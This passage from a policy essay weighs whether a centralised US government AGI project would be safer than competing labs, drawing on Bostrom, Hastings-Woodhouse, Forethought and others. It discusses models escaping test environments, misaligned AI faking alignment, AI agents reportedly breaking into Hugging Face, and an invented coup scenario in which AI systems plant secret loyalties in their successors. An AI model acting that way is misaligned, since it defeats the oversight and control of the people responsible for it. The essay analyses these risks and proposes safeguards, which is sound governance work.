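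That comparison covers only share ownership, and control could be much more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, a class A share carries one vote and a class C share carries 1,000. If 1 per cent of the shares were class C and the rest were class A, the class C holders would have about 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom offers the numbers only as an illustration and would like votes to be widely spread, but founders and governments would have strong reasons to keep the class C shares for themselves.

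A local takeoff would severely strain the model, because the US government would find its promise not to nationalise hardest to keep when the company was most worth seizing. Bostrom suggests writing the promise into treaties and placing data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them if Washington broke the promise. This might deter a seizure, but it would also give more intelligence services a chance to access the AI's weights. The export controls of June 2026 suggest that American officials would not tolerate the arrangement for long.

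### How to stop a project from the inside

The fullest account of how a project could stop itself is Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She asks what would make a centralised US project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise AI development. She argues that the project's leaders should keep checking whether they are on track to control AI more intelligent than people, and should keep open the option of giving up the race if they are not.

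Under her plan, a junior engineer who noticed during training that a model was trying to break out of its test environment could have the training stopped immediately by contacting one designated colleague. The project would keep this colleague away from the model so that the model could not manipulate him. The engineer might then have an hour to justify the halt to the teams responsible for compliance and risk. If they found the threat credible, they would take it to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours, and the board would make the final decision on whether to resume. A saboteur could use this system to halt training, but only briefly, because a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

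The president could also order a halt through the same designated colleague. For urgent warnings to the president, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, an alert system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

The project would also have to stop at planned checkpoints. The board would vote before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model for research, and whenever staff wanted to give it access to more systems or data. Each time, the engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk was acceptably low. American nuclear regulators similarly require reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

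Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of civilian experts on catastrophic AI risks. An act of Congress would make its decisions binding, whereas the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee could only give advice. She prefers to borrow from two nuclear regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members to the Safety Board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. Hastings-Woodhouse would also require a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible. On a five-member board, a two-thirds rule would mean four votes, so members from the president's party could not approve a risky model by themselves.

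This safeguard works only if the president has to respect the board. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a president could do the same to an AI board, they could replace the members who had voted to pause. Qualified members would also be hard to find, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models would already work for the project.

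Other parts of the plan would give the board better information:

- An audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for failures in the project's safety work.
- A separate risk team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint.
- Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to an independent panel, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous.
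- An intelligence office would track Chinese progress and prepare plans for crises, including the theft of the model, a threat of war and an attempted coup by people inside the project.
- A national laboratory would develop ways to check whether other countries were obeying a treaty on AI.

The intelligence office would be separate from the teams building the AI, because people who wanted to go faster might exaggerate how close China was. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress.

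Her plan is hardest to carry out in a local takeoff. She suggests reports every three months in normal times, but she also considers a project in which AI systems speed up research 30-fold. Each three-month report would then cover seven and a half years of progress at the old rate. She would also require a report whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, grew by a set factor. If that factor were two and efficiency normally tripled each year, a 30-fold speed-up would mean that efficiency gains alone triggered a report about every eight days. A board could not study a safety case properly that often.

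Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a hard limit on how much AI can speed up the research. In a local takeoff, the other safeguards would depend on this limit, but it is also the rule that officials racing China would most want to relax. She admits that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, and she thinks it should accept that delay.

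The table compares the designs with the Manhattan Project. "Unclear" means that the proposal leaves the point open.

| Design | Owner | Who commands | Who does the work | Secrecy | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | The state | The president, through Groves | Companies and universities under contract | Very high | The president |
| The Commission's programme | Mostly the companies | Unclear | AI, cloud and data centre companies | Unclear | Congress, by withholding money |
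| Apollo model | Mixed | Civilian officials | Agencies, companies, universities and schools | Low, except for security work | Congress, by withholding money |
| Warp Speed model | The companies | Officials choose the goals; companies run their own work | Several competing companies | Moderate | An independent regulator, if Congress creates one |
| Bostrom's model | Shareholders worldwide | The company's board | The company's staff | Ordinary commercial secrecy, plus protection against spies | The host government, by regulation |
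| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Unclear | Project leaders under the president, within limits set by a board | Government staff and contractors | High | Any engineer for a short time; the president; the board |

### What is the Genesis Mission?

The United States already has a national AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The government described its urgency and ambition as comparable to the Manhattan Project's, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, called AI "the next Manhattan Project" in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

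Through the programme, the department wants to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. More than 15 federal agencies contribute money, data or facilities, and their commitments exceed 5 billion dollars, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies hope to find the causes of chronic disease, improve the electricity grid, analyse data from telescopes and speed up the design of weapon components. They share a computing platform that gives researchers access to data, AI models and the national laboratories' supercomputers.

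On 22 July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects for the Genesis Mission. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Huxiu reports more than 5,000 applications. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, which is led by Idaho National Laboratory and uses AI to design, build and run nuclear reactors. Its 32 partners hope to at least double the speed of the work and cut operating costs by more than half.

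Most of the other teams received small nine-month grants and must then compete for a longer award. The director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects only about one in ten to succeed, and some scientists worry that the short deadline will favour quick results over basic research. In October the department gave 12 more projects $159 million in total, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. That brought its spending on the programme's first year to $434 million, according to UA.News' *US DOE announces $159M in AI grants for science*, which cites Science News.

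When the Department of Energy (2026) announced the first projects, it also said that companies and other partners had promised money, computing time, expertise and access to their models, worth more than $800 million in total. Huxiu reports that Microsoft offered $40 million in cloud computing and $20 million in engineering help, and that IBM offered $50 million in access to quantum computers.

None of this amounts to a centralised project to build superintelligence. Hundreds of teams work on separate scientific problems, and nobody in the programme directs what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train. The programme uses those companies' models along with its own. The work is also fairly open. The department has released some models for anyone to download, and Japan has joined through a billion-dollar partnership. The funding is far too small for a project of that kind, since the whole 5 billion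 dollars is about what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest every two and a half days in 2026.

The official wording makes the programme easy to misunderstand. In July the White House called it a national mission on "AI for science". By October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) used "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" instead. The projects are still much the same kind of work as before. One, for example, aims to shorten the design of specialised chips from months to minutes.

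A government that wanted a centralised project could use the Genesis Mission, which has secure laboratories, supercomputers, and relationships with 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. But the Mission would need far more chips and a very different staff to train a leading model.

### Does the Manhattan Project fit AI?

The Army knew in 1942 that success meant building a working bomb that an aircraft could carry. The first test, in July 1945, showed within seconds that the bomb worked. AGI has no such test, and people who agree on a definition can still disagree about whether a particular model meets it. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even a crude weapon changes how other countries treat it, while the strategic value of AI grows by degrees. An AI project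 could therefore continue for years under emergency rules without anyone being able to declare it finished.

Officials could partly solve this by choosing a narrower goal, such as a system that defends government networks. A local takeoff might also make AI more like the bomb, since a country either has a decisive strategic advantage or lacks one. But a clear goal did not end the American nuclear programme. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, an Arabic translation of his *Financial Times* column, cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about 5.5 trillion dollars, in 1990s money, on the nuclear arms race between 1940 and 1996.

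Tooze's main objection is that AI has a different political economy from the Manhattan Project. That was a state programme, and its success began an era of government funding for big university research. AI grew out of search engines and advertising, as research budgets were moving from the state to private companies. Rich technology companies paid for it at first, and now it depends on Wall Street and risky debt. Its main figures are businesspeople with enormous conflicts of interest, so when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warn that AI is dangerous, people suspect them of trying to protect their market.

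The best reply is that a technology's origins do not determine who will control it later. A government could hire the existing companies, as Groves hired DuPont, and it would have far more relevant expertise to draw on than he did. Private interests were also involved in the nuclear arms race. Tooze himself says that much of the $5.5 trillion went to contractors, who worked hard to keep Washington alarmed so that it would keep spending. But Groves could choose contractors that did not yet have a nuclear business to defend, whereas an American president would have to bargain with AI companies that already have products, shareholders and lobbyists.

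The AI companies' dependence on commercial revenue is a harder problem. If a secret project absorbed OpenAI and Anthropic and stopped serving their customers, it would give up about $135 billion a year, based on press reports of their revenues in summer 2026. That is roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled up to today's economy, and it doesn't include any spending on new chips. The obvious solution is to keep selling to the public, as the Warp Speed and Bostrom models would allow. But the project would then have a commercial purpose as well, and its managers might resist a pause that hurt sales.

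In *Against historic normalization* (2026), Tooze repeats a colleague's point that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Stopping AI development might cause one, so a president who could legally stop a project might not dare to. State ownership would help a little by taking shareholders out of the decision, though suppliers such as Nvidia would still lose business. Bostrom's model could make the problem worse, because more people around the world would lose money whenever a government ordered a pause.

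In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) contrasts how countries secure nuclear weapons with how companies sell AI. Armed forces guard the weapons and use technical systems to prevent anyone from firing them without permission, while AI companies make money by quickly getting as many people as possible to use their models. She cites the Hugging Face breach as evidence that companies cannot yet contain their own AI agents during a test, and suggests delaying the release of more capable models and strictly limiting recursive self-improvement.

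This objection applies to treating private AI companies as if they were running a nuclear programme. It is weaker against a government project, which could keep its models off the market and guard them much more closely. Companies can also sell access to a model without handing over its weights. Customers who use a closed model over the internet never receive the weights, so a company can have millions of users and still keep them in a few data centres.

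The model weights can still be stolen. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, translated in Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, points out that governments can track nuclear material far more easily than the components of AI. Even with Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb, the Soviets needed years to build one, whereas a thief with the weights and enough chips could start using the AI the same day. A former nuclear war planner argues in Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026) that governments can still control scarce inputs, especially advanced chips and large computing clusters. Such controls would limit how many copies a thief could run, but they would not recover the weights. An AI project would therefore need tighter security than Los Alamos, which failed to stop Fuchs.

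Gibbons also compares who makes the final decision. An American president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the heads of AI companies similarly decide alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an illegal order. A chief executive answers mainly to investors and faces no comparable restraints. A government project would put an elected person in charge, which is an improvement by Gibbons's standard. That person would still decide alone, unless Congress also created a board that the president could not overrule or dismiss.

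## Would one government project be safer than several private ones?

A government project with sensible rules could still be more dangerous than the companies it replaced. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. But Forethought is very uncertain about this, and thinks how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

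The comparison assumes that without a government project there would be several companies of similar strength. In a local takeoff, one company would already be far ahead, so the choice might be between a government project and a private one that nobody could match. This weakens some arguments both for and against centralising.

### Racing at home and against China

A company that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to cut its safety tests short. If the government merged the leading American developers, most of this pressure would disappear within the United States, though teams inside the project could still compete with one another. A law could reduce the pressure without a merger. The waiting period Amodei proposed, for example, would hold back every company equally. A merger would also remove some benefits of competition. Companies look for faults in one another's models, and some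 publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals.

A single project's effect on the race with China depends on how it changes the American lead. Suppose American companies would reach a dangerous level of AI a year before Chinese ones, and pooling their chips would bring that date forward by six months. The project could then stop for up to 18 months to work on safety before China caught up. But if Beijing also pooled its chips and gained six months, the American lead would return to one year, and both countries would face the danger sooner. If bureaucracy then delayed the American project by three months, its lead would shrink to nine months.

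Forethought expects China to respond in roughly this way, and so thinks centralising would probably intensify the race. It admits this could be wrong if China lacked the chips to keep up. In 2026 there was little sign of an all-out Chinese effort, so China had plenty of room to speed up. Barnett and Scher warn that an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project could push China into an arms race.

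A longer lead makes AI safer only if the project's leaders use it to slow down. That would be politically difficult if they had justified the project as a way to beat China. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, President Trump rejected slowing down in September because of Chinese competition, saying "Whoever wins AI wins". The Manhattan Project had no American competitor, and it still did not slow down when it became clear that Germany had no bomb.

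Schneier and Sanders describe a public lab with less reason to race. Congress would oversee it, its staff would try to make AI useful rather than build AGI, and it would limit training according to the costs and benefits to the public. Such a lab might well be safer than today's companies, but mostly because its aims are modest. A government that seized a company in the middle of a local takeoff would probably be much more ambitious.

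### Would the weights be harder to steal?

If several companies have equally good models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. Suppose each of four companies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 34 per cent, and a single project would be safer if its own chance was lower than that. The figure for the four companies would be somewhat lower if they used the same software, because the same flaw could then expose all of them at once.

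A single project would probably have better security than any one company, since it would have more money and help from the government's security experts. It would also be a more attractive target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Merging four companies might reduce four security systems to one, but the project's staff and buildings would still be potential weak points. If the project grew larger than the four companies combined, it could have more weak points than they did.

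Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep weights away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive. Barnett and Scher similarly rate the risk of misuse as low in a US National Project and high in a Light-Touch world, partly because they expect developers in a Light-Touch world to keep releasing very capable models for anyone to download. A government could forbid such releases without merging companies. It could also protect several companies at once, or make them meet a strict security standard.

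In a local takeoff, only one company's weights would be much worth stealing, so merging the private projects would not reduce the number of targets. The government could improve that company's security by posting its own people there, as the White House does in *AI 2027*, without taking over its research.

### Would a single project take more care over alignment?

Barnett and Scher think that nobody knows how to align AI much smarter than people, and that building such AI soon would probably lead to human extinction. In the US National Project they describe, AI systems would take over AI research so that the country could advance as fast as possible. A system with aims of its own could pretend to be aligned, and developers in a hurry might not notice. The developers might fail to align it even if alignment turned out to be easy.

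Barnett and Scher list seven kinds of failure that would defeat the project:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- The project provokes a war.
- Progress stalls because of limits in hardware or software.
- The developers lose control of a misaligned AI.
- Better AI does not bring a decisive strategic advantage, perhaps because it cannot overcome another country's nuclear deterrent.
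- The government misuses the AI to seize power, or cannot agree on how to use it.

The project would have to avoid all of these. Even with a 90 per cent chance of getting past each one in turn, it would have only a 48 per cent chance of success. Barnett and Scher would consider 90 per cent far too optimistic for alignment.

They rate the risk of losing control as high in both a National Project and a Light-Touch world. They think centralising would not solve the main problem, but it could make it easier to achieve their preferred solution, an international halt to dangerous AI development until researchers can justify continuing. If one project did all the advanced American work, officials who wanted to stop it would have only one developer to deal with. The project could then start building the technology needed to enforce a halt in other countries.

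That seems right, but the benefit looks small. The United States has only a handful of frontier AI companies, and they all answer to the same government. One letter from the Commerce Department was enough to take two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, and a law like the one Amodei proposed would let officials block training too. Deciding to stop would be harder than giving the order, because the project's leaders would have to admit that their strategy was a mistake, and some of them would have to give up power.

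Barnett and Scher leave open how those leaders would recognise the danger. One warning sign they suggest is that developers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. Developers who fail at that will probably also fail at more complicated kinds of safety. They think that if a government insisted on a National Project, aiming for one specific strategic capability might be much safer than aiming for superintelligence, because the AI might not have to be as intelligent.

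A better argument for having only one project is that each additional developer of superintelligence is another chance to lose control of it, and one failure could be catastrophic. How much a merger would help depends on how similar the developers are. If they all use the same flawed method, cutting their number from four to one reduces the risk very little. If one is much more careless than the rest, most of the danger comes from that one, and the government could shut it down or put its staff under better managers.

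Forethought disagrees with Barnett and Scher most about how likely a catastrophe from misaligned AI is. Forethought's comparison puts the chance below 10 per cent, whereas Barnett and Scher regard catastrophe as the default outcome. Suppose centralising cut this danger by a quarter but raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship by five percentage points. If the danger started at 8 per cent, centralising would remove only two points, but if it started at 80 per cent, it would remove 20. Somebody who thought the two outcomes equally bad would oppose centralising in the first case and support it in the second. Barnett and Scher oppose it anyway, because they don't expect centralising to make AI development safer if the project is still racing, and they think a halt would.

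### From a single project to a seizure of power

A single project would have more money and computing power than any one company, and no Western competitor would know enough to expose its mistakes. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would fall further behind. It would probably be closer to the government too, since a president can work with one project much more easily than with five. Officials could limit these effects by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But the project could stop sharing them if the policy changed, because it wouldn't need to keep selling to survive as a company with competitors does.

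Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines the worst outcome, in which someone uses AI to seize a country. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs many people to cooperate. AI far more capable than today's could remove that need in three ways.

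One risk is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. A president who replaced soldiers and civil servants with AI could give illegal orders without fear of refusal, unless someone had trained the AI to refuse them. In a crisis, an army might rush to deploy robots trained to obey both the law and the president before anyone had decided what they should do when the two conflict.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties, like human spies. The head of an AI project could order its AI researchers to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would then build it into the next, until the armed forces bought a version. In April 2025, people could train AI systems to deceive users only in basic ways that were easy to discover. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar feared that outside auditors would eventually have weaker AI than the project they were auditing.

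The remaining risk is exclusive access to the best models. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if progress sped up, those months would give them an enormous advantage. A chief executive could demand unmonitored use of the best model for the sake of productivity, or a president for the sake of national security. Either could then use it to plan a political campaign, hack into military systems or design weapons.

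Forethought's report on coups includes an invented story in which all three risks combine. In 2030 the American government puts all advanced AI development into Project Prometheus and gives its director, Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once AI can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him.

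Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty, so no security test detects it. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks that contain it. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with another country, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state, perhaps believing that he is preventing a war.

The table sets the main steps of the story beside safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose.

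| Step | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|
| One director controls all advanced AI | Avoid centralising unless other risks require it; divide authority among senior officials; give Congress, the courts and ideally allies a role in oversight |
| AI replaces the researchers | Keep different human teams in charge of different stages of development; protect whistleblowers |
| Only the director can use the best AI adviser | Share its abilities with staff, auditors and politicians from all parties; record and review how people use it |
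| AI systems hide a loyalty in their successors | Train AI to refuse such orders; let independent auditors examine the models, training data and code |
| The armed forces deploy the compromised systems | Use AI from several independent projects; never let one person command enough autonomous weapons for a coup |
| Robots surround the White House | Give people a hard-wired way to switch the robots off; perhaps forbid autonomous weapons to fire on citizens |

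Some of the best of these safeguards become much harder to use once there is only one project. The armed forces can't buy from several independent developers, and auditors can't compare the project's AI with a rival of similar ability. Letting private companies adapt the project's models wouldn't help much, because a loyalty hidden in the original model could survive in all the adapted ones. A digital fingerprint of the weights, another measure in the report, would show whether anyone had altered a model after training, but not whether it was loyal to Reeves from the start.

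A leader with enough power could also remove the safeguards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that other powerful people would resist, and that many would-be dictators are opportunists who would try only if an easy chance came up. This is a good argument for putting safeguards in place early, while nobody knows who might benefit from removing them. It is less reassuring about a project that starts in an emergency, when officials would be tempted to put off any safeguards that slowed the work.

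An elected leader or a company could seize power too. In another of the invented stories, a president keeps the most advanced hacking abilities for himself and a few officials, uses them to take control of the army's robots and dissolves the legislature. In a third, a chief executive whose AI has automated a vast industrial base builds an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break up his monopoly. Barnett and Scher also doubt that keeping several developers would spread power very widely, since they expect AI to bring huge economic inequality anyway. They think more developers might make a seizure of power less likely but would not rule it out.

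All of these scenarios require AI that is better than the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and most also require robots that can replace soldiers. Armed forces had nothing like that in 2026. But a government that built a centralised project to reach superintelligence would be trying to create AI that capable.

### Altman, Ackerman and Thierer

Sam Altman's remark that a government project might be a better way to build AGI was more about democratic authority than safety. He made it while answering questions from the public on X, when he was also renegotiating OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon. According to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026), he believed that an elected government should outrank unelected companies. But he did not think companies should always defer to the government. He called its treatment of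 Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" and said OpenAI would refuse to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal.

Altman does not seem to be campaigning for a national project. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information, describes a later talk to his staff. He discussed an international inspection agency, a merger of the leading labs into an international consortium, and a single developer getting far enough ahead to shut down its rivals' chips. He reportedly preferred the agency and called the last "terrible", but told staff that OpenAI must not lose ground to competitors.

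Alex Karp of Palantir has a less flattering explanation for the AI companies' new interest in government. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) reports that he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic want the state to rescue them from copyright lawsuits and from competition with freely downloadable models. He may be partly right, but he is hardly neutral, since he said many of his own clients would end up suing those companies.

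The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants nationalisation because he distrusts the companies' owners. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. He attacks a bill backed by Anthropic under which regulators could block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing a billion dollars of damage. He treats these thresholds as permission to cause any smaller harm, which is unfair, because other laws could still apply to smaller harms. But it is reasonable to ask why the companies should help write the rules.

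Ackerman (2026) argues in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the companies' owners should get nothing, in reply to readers who took his column for a call to bail the companies out. He calls the issue a "sovereignty question" and sees the Defense Production Act as the legal tool to use. In an earlier Forever Wars essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he admits that the act may not allow outright nationalisation. He proposes waiting until the companies need a rescue and then imposing contract terms close to confiscation. He also wants Congress to restore the old power to requisition property. The owners could still demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, so he would also need sympathetic courts, and he suggests enlarging the Supreme Court if necessary.

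Ackerman's argument that AI is too important to leave to a handful of owners is strong, especially in a local takeoff. But he imagines the armed forces taking operational control of data centres while the owners fight in court, which could give a president and a few generals the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. He needs a good account of who would control the military's AI. He wants to use presidential power to strengthen democracy, but whoever won the next election would have that power too.

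Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI in any form, including partial shareholdings. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try them. If the government owned AI companies, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He also thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows a danger to free speech. He would rather address AI's problems through broad taxes and rules that apply to everybody.

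His argument about speech applies directly to a government that owned the AI systems people use to find information and write. His argument about innovation could also support a government project, since someone who fears that AI is already improving too fast might welcome delays caused by committees. The innovation argument also assumes that there are competitors. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) makes a related point against Bernie Sanders's plan, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in voting shares and give the government seats on their boards. In the 2010s many serious people thought Facebook's dominance would last unless the government acted, but teenagers left for other services. In a local takeoff, however, the leader's AI might improve so quickly that nobody could offer a comparable alternative.

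### What would change the answer

Forethought's conclusion is most convincing in a diffuse takeoff. The leading companies would be close enough in capability to check one another's models, and the armed forces could buy from several of them. A merger would end that balance, and a law might solve the racing problem without one. Rising costs would not necessarily force the companies to merge either. If advanced AI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the customers equally and both cover their training costs.

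In a local takeoff, that balance is already gone. Leaving the leading company alone would give its chief executive much of the exclusive access that makes a government project frightening. Forethought suggests limiting the company's lead by putting it under outside oversight, making it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and requiring it to sell other developers the weights of some older models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. A leader whose methods were 243 times as efficient as its rivals' would then have to sell them a model only a factor of ten behind its best. This would reduce its dominance, but also give thieves more targets and more people access to dangerous capabilities.

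A compromise between one government project and several private ones might suit a local takeoff better. Forethought suggests a central project that would do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. Private companies would then adapt models nearly as good as the best ones and sell access to them. The government would control how fast capability advanced, and many people outside it would still have powerful AI. But the project would need unusually good auditors, because a fault or hidden loyalty from the first stage could end up in every company's product.

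If the government is untrustworthy, concentration of power matters more than everything else. Strong security would hide the government's misuse of AI as well as protect the weights from spies. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance because it was a separate company, whereas the head of a government project who refused could be removed. A company's refusal protects the public only if the government cannot get what it wants from somebody else, so the leading company's independence would be especially valuable in a local takeoff. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) proposes building the refusal into the models, much as privacy activists built encryption tools to keep governments out. However, a government that owned the project could retrain the models.

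The trustworthiness of a centralised project can also change at the next election, when the careful president who created it might be replaced by someone less careful. The project's rules would therefore have to keep it safe even under a president its founders would never have chosen.

Careless companies strengthen the case for intervention, but the right intervention depends on why they are careless. If they skimp on safety because they fear one another, either a merger or a law that binds all of them could help. If nobody knows how to control advanced AI, a government project with the same researchers and methods would have the same problem. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, and officials would not have found out any sooner just by owning the company. They would have needed better monitoring, which they could also require of a private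 company.

A government takeover makes most sense if the companies are careless, regulation has failed to restrain them, and the government would be more careful than they are. In late 2026 there was some evidence that the companies were careless. Congress had not yet tried the kind of law that would test whether regulation could restrain them, and the president was less willing to slow down than the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they were. If neither the companies nor the government can be trusted, Barnett and Scher's proposed halt becomes more attractive, but untrustworthy governments would have to agree to it and enforce it.

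## Who inside the country could influence such a project?

Once a government has started an AI project, outsiders could change it mainly through people who already work on it, fund it or direct it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (around 2014), Brian Tomasik wrote that the best approach depends on how AI develops. If a few developers will control the outcome, he advised people who care about the outcome to focus on "a core group of AI experts, or maybe their military / corporate leaders". If society as a whole will shape AI, he thought political institutions and non-technical thinkers would matter more. Tomasik considered gradual change across society more likely, but he accepted that a government might take over AI development, as in the Manhattan Project, and keep its advances secret.

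Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (2013) predicted that the American military would at some point confiscate the leading project from a company such as Google or Facebook. It gave three ways this might not happen: AI could improve explosively before anybody realised, the developers could stay hidden, or they could move to a country that protected them.

A group's influence over such a project would depend on whether it knew about the project in time, whether the project needed something from it, and whether the project's leaders could bypass it. The table gives rough answers for a government-directed project during a local takeoff.

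| Group | Would it know in time? | What would the project need from it? | Could the leaders bypass it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Yes, probably first | Cooperation at the start | Not easily at first, but easily once officials control the company |
| Researchers and engineers | Many would | Skilled work, until AI can do it | One at a time, yes; all together, only after automation |
| Outside evaluators | Only with access to unreleased models | Public trust | Yes, by ending their access |
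| Officials and advisers | A few would | Advice and administration | Yes, unless the law requires their approval |
| Congress | A few members would | Money and new laws | Partly, with private money and existing powers |
| Courts | Only if somebody sues | Rulings that its orders are legal | Hard to defy, but easy to outpace |
| Voters | Probably late | Support at the next election | Yes, until then |
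| Research institutes and funders | Rarely | Ideas and trained people | Yes |

### Company leaders

The chief executive of the leading company would control the staff, weights and chips that the government wanted, and could offer early cooperation in exchange for written limits on how officials used the model. The offer would lose its value once the weights were on a government network and officials could direct the staff. If a rival's models were nearly as good, the government could also go to the rival, as the Pentagon did after it fell out with Anthropic.

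Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 many industry leaders agreed that AI progress might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. A company far ahead of the rest would not have this excuse, because it could slow down and still keep its lead.

Novak argues in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This* that executives have humoured President Trump to win contracts and lenient regulation, and may do so less once Democrats in Congress can investigate them. In Anthropic's case, regulation is a better explanation than contracts, which are a weak one because its Pentagon agreement was tiny compared with its revenue. The Commerce Department had shown that it could take two of Anthropic's models offline in an evening.

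Executives' public warnings are a poor guide to what they would do. After the November elections, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people might lose control of AI that improved itself. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by Common Dreams, pointed out that Wang had not said that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it.

### Google's engineers and Project Maven

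In 2018 Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

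The protesters won because they found out in time and Google needed them more than it needed one small contract. But the Pentagon was able to replace Google with Palantir and other companies, and Maven became a widely used military system. In February 2025 Google dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security.

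Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI tried again in early 2026, after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, by signing an open letter that urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take on the work Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon soon had agreements with eight AI companies. In a local takeoff, staff at the leading company would have more leverage, because the Pentagon could not buy a comparable model elsewhere.

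### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They warned that automated research might speed up AI development until people could no longer understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown yet. Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures.

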